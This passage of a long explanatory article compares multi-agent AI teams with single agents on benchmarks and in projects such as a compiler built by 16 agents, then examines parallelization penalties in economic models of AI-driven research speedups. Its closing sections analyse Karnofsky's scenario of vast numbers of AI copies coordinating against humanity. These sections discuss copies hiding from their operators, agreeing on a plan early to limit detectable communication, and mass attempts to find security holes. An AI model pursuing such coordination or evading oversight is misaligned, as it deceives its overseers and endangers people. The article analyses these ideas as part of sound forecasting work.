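| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
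| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

In Finance-Agent, one agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news about it and a third looked at its operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and examined less material.

PlanCraft tasks are short sequences of steps. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks on the grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The recipe takes one step to look up and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. The other two used up steps and messages from a fixed budget. Difficulty alone can't explain the contrast with Finance-Agent, because the researchers rated the two benchmarks almost equally complex, at 0.42 and 0.41.

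The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench used only 20 tasks for each combination, and the best team's 2% deficit on SWE-bench Verified amounts to about two tasks out of 160. The budgets also weren't equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but estimate that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

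Across all six benchmarks, a single agent's score was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Once one agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks alone, adding agents rarely helped. When the researchers checked this rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it was right for 94% of the combinations. Part of the reason is that a team can raise a score of 80% by at most 20 points, while the overhead of coordinating stays the same.

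The 45% threshold is imprecise because it comes from dividing one fitted constant by another, and the first could easily be zero. Workbench is an exception, since the best team there improved on a single agent that already scored 63%. The full model correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. In the published article, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

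Kim and colleagues' view of better models changed as their data grew. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, on Google's research blog, Kim and Liu (2026) wrote that smarter models accelerate the need for teams, provided the structure is right. The title of the journal article suggests the opposite. Lyu and colleagues' results are consistent with both views, depending on whether cost is held equal. Subagents still raised Opus 5.5's score on ProgramBench from 90.7%, far above the threshold, but at three times the cost. At equal cost, single agents were usually at least as good. Kim and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's models are stronger, so more tasks would now fall above the threshold.

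### Learning the same thing many times

When a team splits a job, each member has to learn things that one person doing the whole job would learn only once. In the code-repair experiment described under Gustafson's law, an agent given one module to repair took about three times as long as a single agent repairing all the modules took per module. This was partly because the agent with one module had to read the program first.

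Suppose one agent takes 100 minutes to do a job and spends the first 10 reading the existing code. If five agents each read the code for 10 minutes and then split the other 90 minutes of work, they finish in 28 minutes. The speedup is 3.6, the same as Amdahl's formula gives if a tenth of the job is serial. But repeated reading costs more than a serial step would, because all five agents use many tokens while they read, whereas in a serial step four of them would be waiting and using few. The five agents work a total of 140 minutes, compared with 100 for one agent. A hundred agents would finish in 10.9 minutes but work a total of 1,090, so the job would be done 9.2 times as fast at nearly 11 times the cost.

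Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, call this repeated learning the *re-exploration cost*. They combine it with the cost of reconciling the results, a coherency cost, in a rule for when to work in parallel. A group of subtasks that don't depend on one another should run in parallel only if

longest subtask + re-exploration + reconciling < sum of all the subtasks

Suppose four subtasks take 10 minutes each, and running them in parallel adds 5 minutes of re-exploration and 10 of reconciling. The parallel run takes 25 minutes, compared with 40 for one agent. With two subtasks and the same overhead, the parallel run still takes 25 minutes, but one agent would finish in 20.

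To use the rule, an orchestrator has to predict how long the work will take, which language models do badly. They tend to give the time a human would need. Lin and colleagues asked a model to predict the running time and number of output tokens for 59 subtasks. On a scale where 1 means the predictions ranked the subtasks correctly and 0 means no relation, the time predictions scored 0.16 and the token predictions 0.77. Their system, SquidAgent, therefore uses token predictions to plan. This works less well for jobs that spend most of their time waiting for tools.

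SquidAgent also tries to reduce both costs. Each subagent starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, like the forks described in the section on coherency, so it already has the plan. Before a group starts, the orchestrator writes down shared conventions, such as names and formats. It runs the group in parallel only if it expects that one agent would need more than 1.9 times as many tokens to do all the group's work as the slowest subagent and the conventions need together. The large margin allows for errors in these predictions.

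The researchers tested SquidAgent on nine tasks of their own, including a video game, an online shop and a linear algebra tutorial. All the systems ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. SquidAgent was 2.6 times as fast as a single Claude Code agent and scored about the same for quality, 98% against 97%. Another Claude model marked the quality checklists. Flow and MacNet, two older systems that run agents in parallel, produced fewer words per second than the single agent.

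On four of the tasks, the full SquidAgent system produced 42.9 words a second. It produced 30.9 without the inherited conversation and 29.1 when it ran every eligible group in parallel. In a mathematics reference book, for example, it was faster to write the six chapters at the same time but the four appendices, which refer to each other, one at a time. Words per second favours wordy systems, so the time saved is better evidence.

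### Fresh contexts and speedups above N

Splitting a job can also make each worker better at its part. This happens with processors when a job's data is too big for one cache. Suppose a program keeps reading 8 megabytes of data in random order, and each processor has a 2-megabyte cache. A read takes 1 nanosecond from the cache and 5 from main memory. One processor finds a quarter of what it needs in its cache, so its reads take 4 nanoseconds on average. If four processors each take a quarter of the data, it all fits in their caches and every read takes 1 nanosecond. Each of the four is then four times as fast as the single processor, so the speedup is 16, more than the 4 expected from the number of processors alone.

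A context window resembles a cache in this respect. Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system describes a single agent that was asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. It searched for them one after another and failed. A lead agent with subagents found them, because each subagent had its own window of 200,000 tokens and passed only relevant information to the lead agent. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone.

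Anthropic's teams of research agents used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times), so the comparison is not at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues note that Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reading more, which a single agent could also do with enough time and a way to clear its context window.

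Anthropic also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, a speedup of up to 10 times, by running three to five subagents at once and letting each use three or more tools at once. That put at least nine to fifteen searches under way at a time, so the result isn't evidence of a speedup greater than N, the number of parallel workers. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, and the agents distracted one another with updates. According to Anthropic, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, most programming has fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does.

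The single worker's handicap behind such speedups, mentioned under the universal scalability law, can be avoided. One worker can always do the work of each team member in turn. The processor can work through its data in blocks that fit its cache, if the program allows that order, and a single agent can finish one part, write notes and start a new session with an empty context window. N workers can't be more than N times as fast as a single worker who does this.

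Lyu and colleagues tried this on their three hard tasks. They took the program that a single agent had built over 8 to 12 hours, when its progress had slowed. One copy of the agent resumed its long conversation, while another cleared its context window every three hours and continued from the files. The cleared agent was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons. By the end the two were usually close, but on delta with GPT-6.1 Sol the cleared agent finished clearly higher. In that comparison, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it passed the same tests as at the start. The cleared agent tried a wide range of options and was passing 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

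The researchers also started a new team from the same files. It improved the program sooner than the cleared agent but cost 1.3 to 5 times as much. At equal cost, the team scored about the same as the cleared agent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5 points lower with GPT-6.1 Sol. On these tasks, clearing one agent's context window therefore helped about as much as using subagents for the same money.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

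Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes Anthropic's largest published test of a programming team. In two weeks, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch. A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working version of Linux on three kinds of processor.

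The team had no orchestrator and exchanged no messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, worked in its own copy of the code, merged its changes and released the task. Its session then ended, and a new one began with an empty context window. Agents spent considerable time at the start of each session working out the state of the project, so Carlini had them keep detailed progress notes.

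For much of the project, the work was easy to divide. The compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, and each agent picked a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different small program and tried to get it to compile.

Then the agents turned to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and progress stopped. The kernel was one giant task, and every agent ran into the same bug. Each one fixed it and they overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one at that stage.

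Carlini solved this by changing the test to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault lay in the files that the new compiler had handled. Agents with different sets of files found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. The original test had revealed only one bug at a time, even though the bugs were independent. Some remaining bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took further work.

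Toward the end, new features frequently broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. Programs built with the finished compiler still run slower than those GCC builds with all its optimizations switched off, and the compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

Nobody had a single agent attempt the same compiler, so the project has no measured speedup. Neither do the larger runs already described, Cursor's browser and the 950-agent search of DNA data. They show that hundreds of agents can work on one project, but not how much faster they were than ten would have been.

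The table lists four features that make a task suit a team, with the evidence for each and its main limits.

| Feature of the task | Evidence that it helps | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| It divides into independent parts | Kim and colleagues found teams 57–81% better than one agent on financial analysis, and 39–70% worse on crafting tasks that form a chain | On ProgramBench, subagents wrote modules in parallel but saved no time, because the tests needed the whole program |
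| Its results are cheap to check | Carlini's agents worked in parallel when each had its own failing test, and stalled when they had one test between them | With a reference program to check against, GPT-5.6 Sol alone recovered most of the subagents' gain |
| Its parts share little information | On Lua, a link between modules that no agent was responsible for cost the team 69 tests; teams in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment were slower than one agent when they chose their own tasks | Agreeing on conventions first helps, as in SquidAgent, but takes time |
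| It is too long for one context window | Anthropic's research system answered questions that defeated one agent; agents that started afresh improved programs faster in all six of Lyu and colleagues' comparisons | One agent that clears its window gets about the same gain for the same money, only later |

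## From numbers of copies to speed of research

Researchers have timed teams of at most a few dozen agents against a single agent, but some writers on advanced AI assume hundreds of millions of copies. Holden Karnofsky, for example, argued in a Cold Takes essay that AIs no more capable than people could defeat all of humanity if they tried, because there would be so many of them.

The argument needs three premises: very many copies can run at once, their work adds up, and the total exceeds what people can do.

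The first premise is the best supported, because the hardware that trains a model can also run many copies of it. Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, which could bring their number into the billions. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Karnofsky, suggests there could be tens or hundreds of billions, at which point machines would do most of the world's thinking.

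The third premise doesn't follow from the starting numbers, since people would still outnumber the copies by more than ten to one. Karnofsky relies on the number of copies growing and on each copy having the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist or a software engineer.

The second premise gets the least attention. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose the AIs coordinate with one another against humanity. This assumption covers whether they would want to work together, but not how much they would gain from it. If 1% of a job is serial, 300 million copies finish it at most 100 times as fast as one copy. On 300 million unrelated jobs, they do 300 million times as much work as one copy in the same time.

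The essay's scenario includes both kinds of work. Copies can trade on financial markets, recruit human allies and search companies' software for security holes without knowing much about one another's progress. Developing a new weapon is more sequential, because what to build next depends on the results of the last test. Research also matters for the first premise, since the population grows faster if the copies find more efficient ways to run. Economists have tried to estimate how much faster research goes when more people do it.

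### The parallelization penalty

Their usual starting point is an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes it as

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent β is above zero and makes each further percentage gain harder than the last. The exponent λ, the *parallelization penalty*, is at most 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, researchers waste some of their effort duplicating one another's work or coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes". L^λ is the *effective research effort*.

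The lower λ is, the more researchers it takes to double effective effort. It takes about three times as many if λ is 0.6, nearly six times as many if it is 0.4, and 32 times as many if it is 0.2.

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some sign of publication bias. Estimates were higher when studies measured research effort by labour. The studies relate new knowledge to the resources spent on producing it, and some compare whole countries, so they give little evidence of how well the thousandth researcher in one laboratory works with the other 999.

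AI forecasters have mostly used higher values. A 2023 forecasting model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used 0.7. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering it to 0.1 delays full automation by five years with the model's best-guess settings and by two years with its aggressive ones. In a later discussion, Davidson suggested 0.4 as a median. He added that there is very little evidence to determine the value, and that another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, thinks there is some evidence for values as low as 0.2.

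One reason for the disagreement is that steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. If technology grows at a constant percentage rate, L^λ must be rising exactly as fast as A^β, so

λ/β = (growth rate of technology) / (growth rate of the number of researchers)

Suppose the efficiency of algorithms doubles 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubles. λ = 0.7 with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.28 with β = 0.2 fit this equally well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a more detailed model, where the data identify λ only jointly with other constants.

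With λ = 0.4, 1,000 researchers are worth one researcher working 16 times as fast, which seems far too low for a laboratory of that size. The same λ implies that 1,000 researchers are 2.5 times as productive as 100, which is much easier to believe. The penalty for adding researchers may therefore be light in small groups and heavy in large ones, which a single λ can't express.

### A curve without a ceiling

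Effective effort under a power law such as L^λ grows without limit, whereas speedup under Amdahl's law approaches a ceiling. The table compares them, taking one researcher's effort as 1.

| Researchers or copies | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | Amdahl's law, 1% serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 5.3 | 28 | 145 | 98 |
| 200,000 | 11 | 132 | 1,516 | 100 |
| 300 million | 50 | 2,460 | 122,000 | 100 |

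With λ = 0.4, 200,000 copies are worth about 130 researchers' effort, and by the same measure a company with 4,000 human researchers is worth 28. The copies are nearly five times as productive as the company, even if each is only as good and as fast as a person. Under Amdahl's law with a 1% serial fraction, 4,000 people already do the work of 98, so the copies would add only about 2%.

Over a small range of N, the number of workers, Amdahl's curve looks much like a power law. Its apparent exponent λ at a given N is (1 − σ)/(1 + σ(N − 1)), where σ is the serial fraction. For σ = 0.01, λ is 0.5 at 100 workers, 0.09 at 1,000 and 0.0005 at 200,000. Someone who measured 0.5 around 100 workers and assumed it stayed constant would expect 200,000 workers to be 45 times as fast as 100, when they would be only about twice as fast.

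Historical data can't rule out an error of this kind, because the number of researchers in a field usually grows by a modest percentage each year and has never suddenly grown fifty-fold. A power law is still a reasonable guess for a whole field of science, where a newcomer can usually find a neglected question, but Amdahl's law suits a single project better.

### Copies and speed in a model of AI research

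The most detailed use of λ for AI is in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AIs working on a fixed stock of hardware improve AI software, which makes them better researchers, so they improve the software faster still.

Davidson and Houlden start from the moment when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the thinking done at the company by 900. They assume that thinking and computing power for experiments contribute equally to software progress, which gives thinking an exponent of 0.5, and they set λ at 0.6. The penalty applies to the number of copies but not to their speed:

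- 30 times as many researchers make progress 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8 times as fast.
- Researchers who think 30 times as fast make progress 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast.

Together these give a factor of about 15. The same 900-fold increase in thinking would give a factor of 7.7 if it all came from extra copies and 30 if it all came from speed. If λ were 0.2, the combined factor would be about 8.

Davidson and Houlden compared this with other estimates. Five AI researchers they cite were asked directly how much the change would speed up AI progress. Their answers ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20, which implies about 10 for software alone. Their answers about each source of speedup separately implied a factor of 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AIs would already have found the easier improvements.

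Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total thinking put into it doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, and their median for r is 1.2. The penalty also affects how fast progress accelerates. With their median values, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. They also assume that r falls as software approaches its limits.

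Their simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both hardware and software.

Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence about λ. They rank it the least important of their four main inputs because the historical data used to estimate r already include its effect. This reasoning holds only if λ stays the same when the population of researchers grows far beyond anything in those data. A commenter on the online posting of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried more generally that readers would mistake the formality of the estimates for evidence. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers not to trust the exact numbers.

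### A slowed-down company and a sped-up one

Because data are scarce, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) use a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total computing power for AI research, measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
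| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like today's median | Like today's mix | All like the world's 100 best |
| Total computing power (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI copies that run 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of thinking time in one calendar year. Ryan Greenblatt argues that if SlowCorp would achieve far less than NormalCorp, then moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring a gain of similar size. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of its year or less. Full automation should then speed up progress at least 10 times, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

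AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many staff as NormalCorp, but NormalCorp has only five times as many as SlowCorp. Greenblatt chose these numbers to allow for a penalty that gets worse with size. With λ = 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger one, each step changes effective effort about threefold.

The comparison depends on symmetry, and Greenblatt discusses several reasons to doubt it. A week may be too short for people to get anything started. A company may also have roughly the right balance of staff and chips today, so that it would lose a lot from having fewer people but gain little from having more. Greenblatt replies that the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and researchers kept finding uses for it, so today's balance isn't special. Aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people could also argue that they were already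 near the point of diminishing returns and would gain little from speeding up to human speed, and they would be wrong.

One commenter on the post argued that research is limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which has hardly grown because the largest runs grow along with the supply of chips. If so, the growth in computing power since 2012 doesn't show that researchers can always use more of it. The commenter suggested that nobody could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. By a rough estimate, this would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a company moving 20 times as fast could accept. Greenblatt also pointed out that old ideas such as the transformer,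 the design behind today's language models, are still in use at far larger scales than researchers first tested.

Another commenter objected that SlowCorp would fail because its staff would be using methods designed for companies with far fewer chips per person, and because today's largest training runs take longer than a week. In a world that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions, people would have developed training methods that finish in a day. The commenter thought the fair comparison was with a SlowCorp that had such methods, and had no idea how well it would do. The objection is serious because the argument depends on readers having a reliable intuition about SlowCorp, and much of that intuition may come from picturing a company in chaos.

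A third commenter expected a speedup nearer 10 than 20, because a thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt had assumed in the post that the copies would think differently enough for this not to matter much. Greenblatt replied that the penalties on parallel work might be heavy in practice, but that speed matters more. With λ = 0.4, the harshest value Greenblatt had heard of, having 50 times as many workers is worth about as much as making the workers 5 times as fast, and these copies are already 50 times as fast.

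A fourth suggested drawing imaginary trees of discoveries to see how the speedup depends on whether they are wide or deep. This applies the critical path, from the section on dependency chains, to a whole field. Greenblatt doubted that the exercise would add much to what can be learned from how AI companies divide up research now and from what economists have found.

### Can the limit rise fast enough?

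Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, objects to the power law itself in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that standard growth models implausibly allow research to go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers, since each doubling of researchers speeds it up by the same proportion. As an example, he imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Hiring every engineer in the world wouldn't be enough, because the engineers would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

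Better tools could shorten this. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology* and gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. At any moment, effective research effort is limited by the number of researchers available or the number that current tools can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. Trammell thinks the number available has usually been the smaller one. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers much faster than the tools improve.

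What happens after automation then depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the standard models give the right answer.
- If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, without further acceleration.

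With the median values in Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number of copies speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.3, while each doubling of the software level slows it by a factor of 2^0.25 because new ideas become harder to find. If the company already has more copies than it can use, progress slows down unless the limit on useful copies rises by at least 78% each time the number of copies doubles. With a higher r, the limit could rise more slowly without progress slowing down.

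Trammell gives two reasons why AI research in particular can't be split without limit. Training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

The second limit is easier to raise than the first. Trammell expects a large one-time jump when AIs take over from people, because new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records. Davidson and Houlden guessed that a group of copies could become 3 to 10 times as capable by exchanging their internal calculations directly instead of writing to each other. But neither shared knowledge nor direct exchange shortens a training run.

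Forethought's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions concludes that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the *generation time*, the time from one AI system to the better one it builds, shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes three months, there are only four in a year, and capability stays finite however large the improvements are. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity, but growth can still be faster than exponential and the explosion very fast.

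Davidson and Houlden allowed for this in a variant of their model. Each time the speed of progress doubles, the company uses some of its software gains to halve the length of training runs. The chance of three years' progress in one year falls only from 57% to 56%. However, the variant assumes that training can always be made shorter, which Trammell doubts.

Trammell's argument also covers only the discovery of ideas, where a second copy of a blueprint adds no value. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, so an economy in which robots build more robots could keep speeding up even if research didn't.

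Trammell claims that forecasts need a number that almost nobody has studied, but doesn't conclude that these limits will prevent or even delay an explosion. To measure it, researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and record how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They could then see where extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools move that point. The paper behind the article also suggests looking at past improvements to such a model. If the improvements work independently, different teams could have found them at the same time, but if each works only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order.

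### Faster copies and shared experiments

The best reply to doubts that many copies would achieve much is that each copy could also work faster than a person, which would shorten the serial part of a job as well as the rest. Amodei expects models that work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Liang argues that insight is fundamentally serial, so extra agents don't help to produce new AI designs, but also that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of insight into a few days. Liang mostly asserts that insight is serial rather than demonstrating it. Mathematicians and AI agents regularly have new ideas about separate problems at the same time, though an idea that builds on another has to come after it.

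The gain from speed is smaller if the copies have to wait for something that doesn't speed up with them. Suppose a research project alternates between 20 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for an experiment. If AIs do the first part 50 times as fast, a cycle takes 10.4 days instead of 30, so the project goes 2.9 times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming were instant, it would go only 3 times as fast. Amodei makes the same point about the response times of the physical world and of other software.

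Computing hardware imposes a similar limit, since the copies share it. In Greenblatt's example, a fifth of AutomatedCorp's chips run the researchers, and the remaining 8 million are divided among 200,000 copies, about 40 chips each. Because a copy thinks 50 times as fast as a person, it has less than one chip-hour for each hour of human-equivalent work, compared with 2,500 for a researcher at NormalCorp. According to Davidson and Houlden, AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought they would be only 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. But AutomatedCorp's researchers would have thousands of times less computing power for the same amount of work, far outside the range the interviewees were considering.

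The disagreement is therefore about how well extra thinking can replace experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, it can do so without limit, though with diminishing returns. A thousand times as much thinking on the same chips makes progress 32 times as fast. In the project with the 10-day experiment, extra thinking could never make progress more than 3 times as fast unless it led to a shorter experiment. Researchers can shorten experiments by testing ideas on a smaller model, stopping unpromising runs early and avoiding runs wasted on bugs, but how much shorter they could get is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that almost no evidence exists on how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, since studies of AI's help to programmers don't report their results in a usable form. It also notes that gains on people's own tasks overstate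 the gain in research, because labour is only part of what research requires.

### Independent tasks and identical ideas

Many goals divide into independent tasks, as OpenAI's list of mathematics problems did, and extra copies then increase throughput almost in proportion to their number. Large numbers of copies help even more with goals that need only one success among many attempts. If each attempt to break into a computer system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. This applies to the part of Karnofsky's scenario in which AIs search for security holes, so large numbers of copies are worrying even where they don't speed up any one piece of work.

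The 63% depends on the attempts being independent, and copies of one model often aren't. If all thousand copies try the same trick, their combined chance of success is still one in a thousand. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, 30 debating copies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent answers on hard questions. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other.

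Copies are easier to change than people, though. A company can give them different instructions, data or further training, and Trammell expects AI teams to eventually be more varied than human ones. The simplest way to vary their work is to assign each copy a different problem, but this requires a list of problems. In research, making that list is often the hard part, and copies that choose their own directions may all choose the same ones.

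### One plan and many copies

Human organisations face the same laws. Their members exchange information by talking and writing, and a new recruit may need months to become useful. Neither 300 million copies nor 300 million people would achieve 300 million times what one of them does, so the limit on copies isn't much comfort. Karnofsky's conclusion only requires the copies to lose less to coordination than the people opposing them, or to lose more and make up for it with speed.

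It is uncertain whether they would. Copies can read a message in seconds and don't leave to work for a competitor. But people have had centuries to develop ways of working together that need little communication, such as prices, contracts, professional standards and chains of command. AI agents can borrow some of these, as Cursor's agents did with planners and workers, but nobody has tried them with millions of copies working on one project.

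A goal that needs a single coherent plan would be the most difficult. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs spread across many companies mostly behave well until they see a chance to act together, and then they act decisively. They would all need to know when to act and what each should do. Copies of one model might often reach the same decision from the same evidence without communicating, but copies at different companies see different evidence. They would also be hiding from the people who run them, so every message would risk discovery. They could agree on a plan early and then communicate little, but such a plan would be hard to change if something went wrong.
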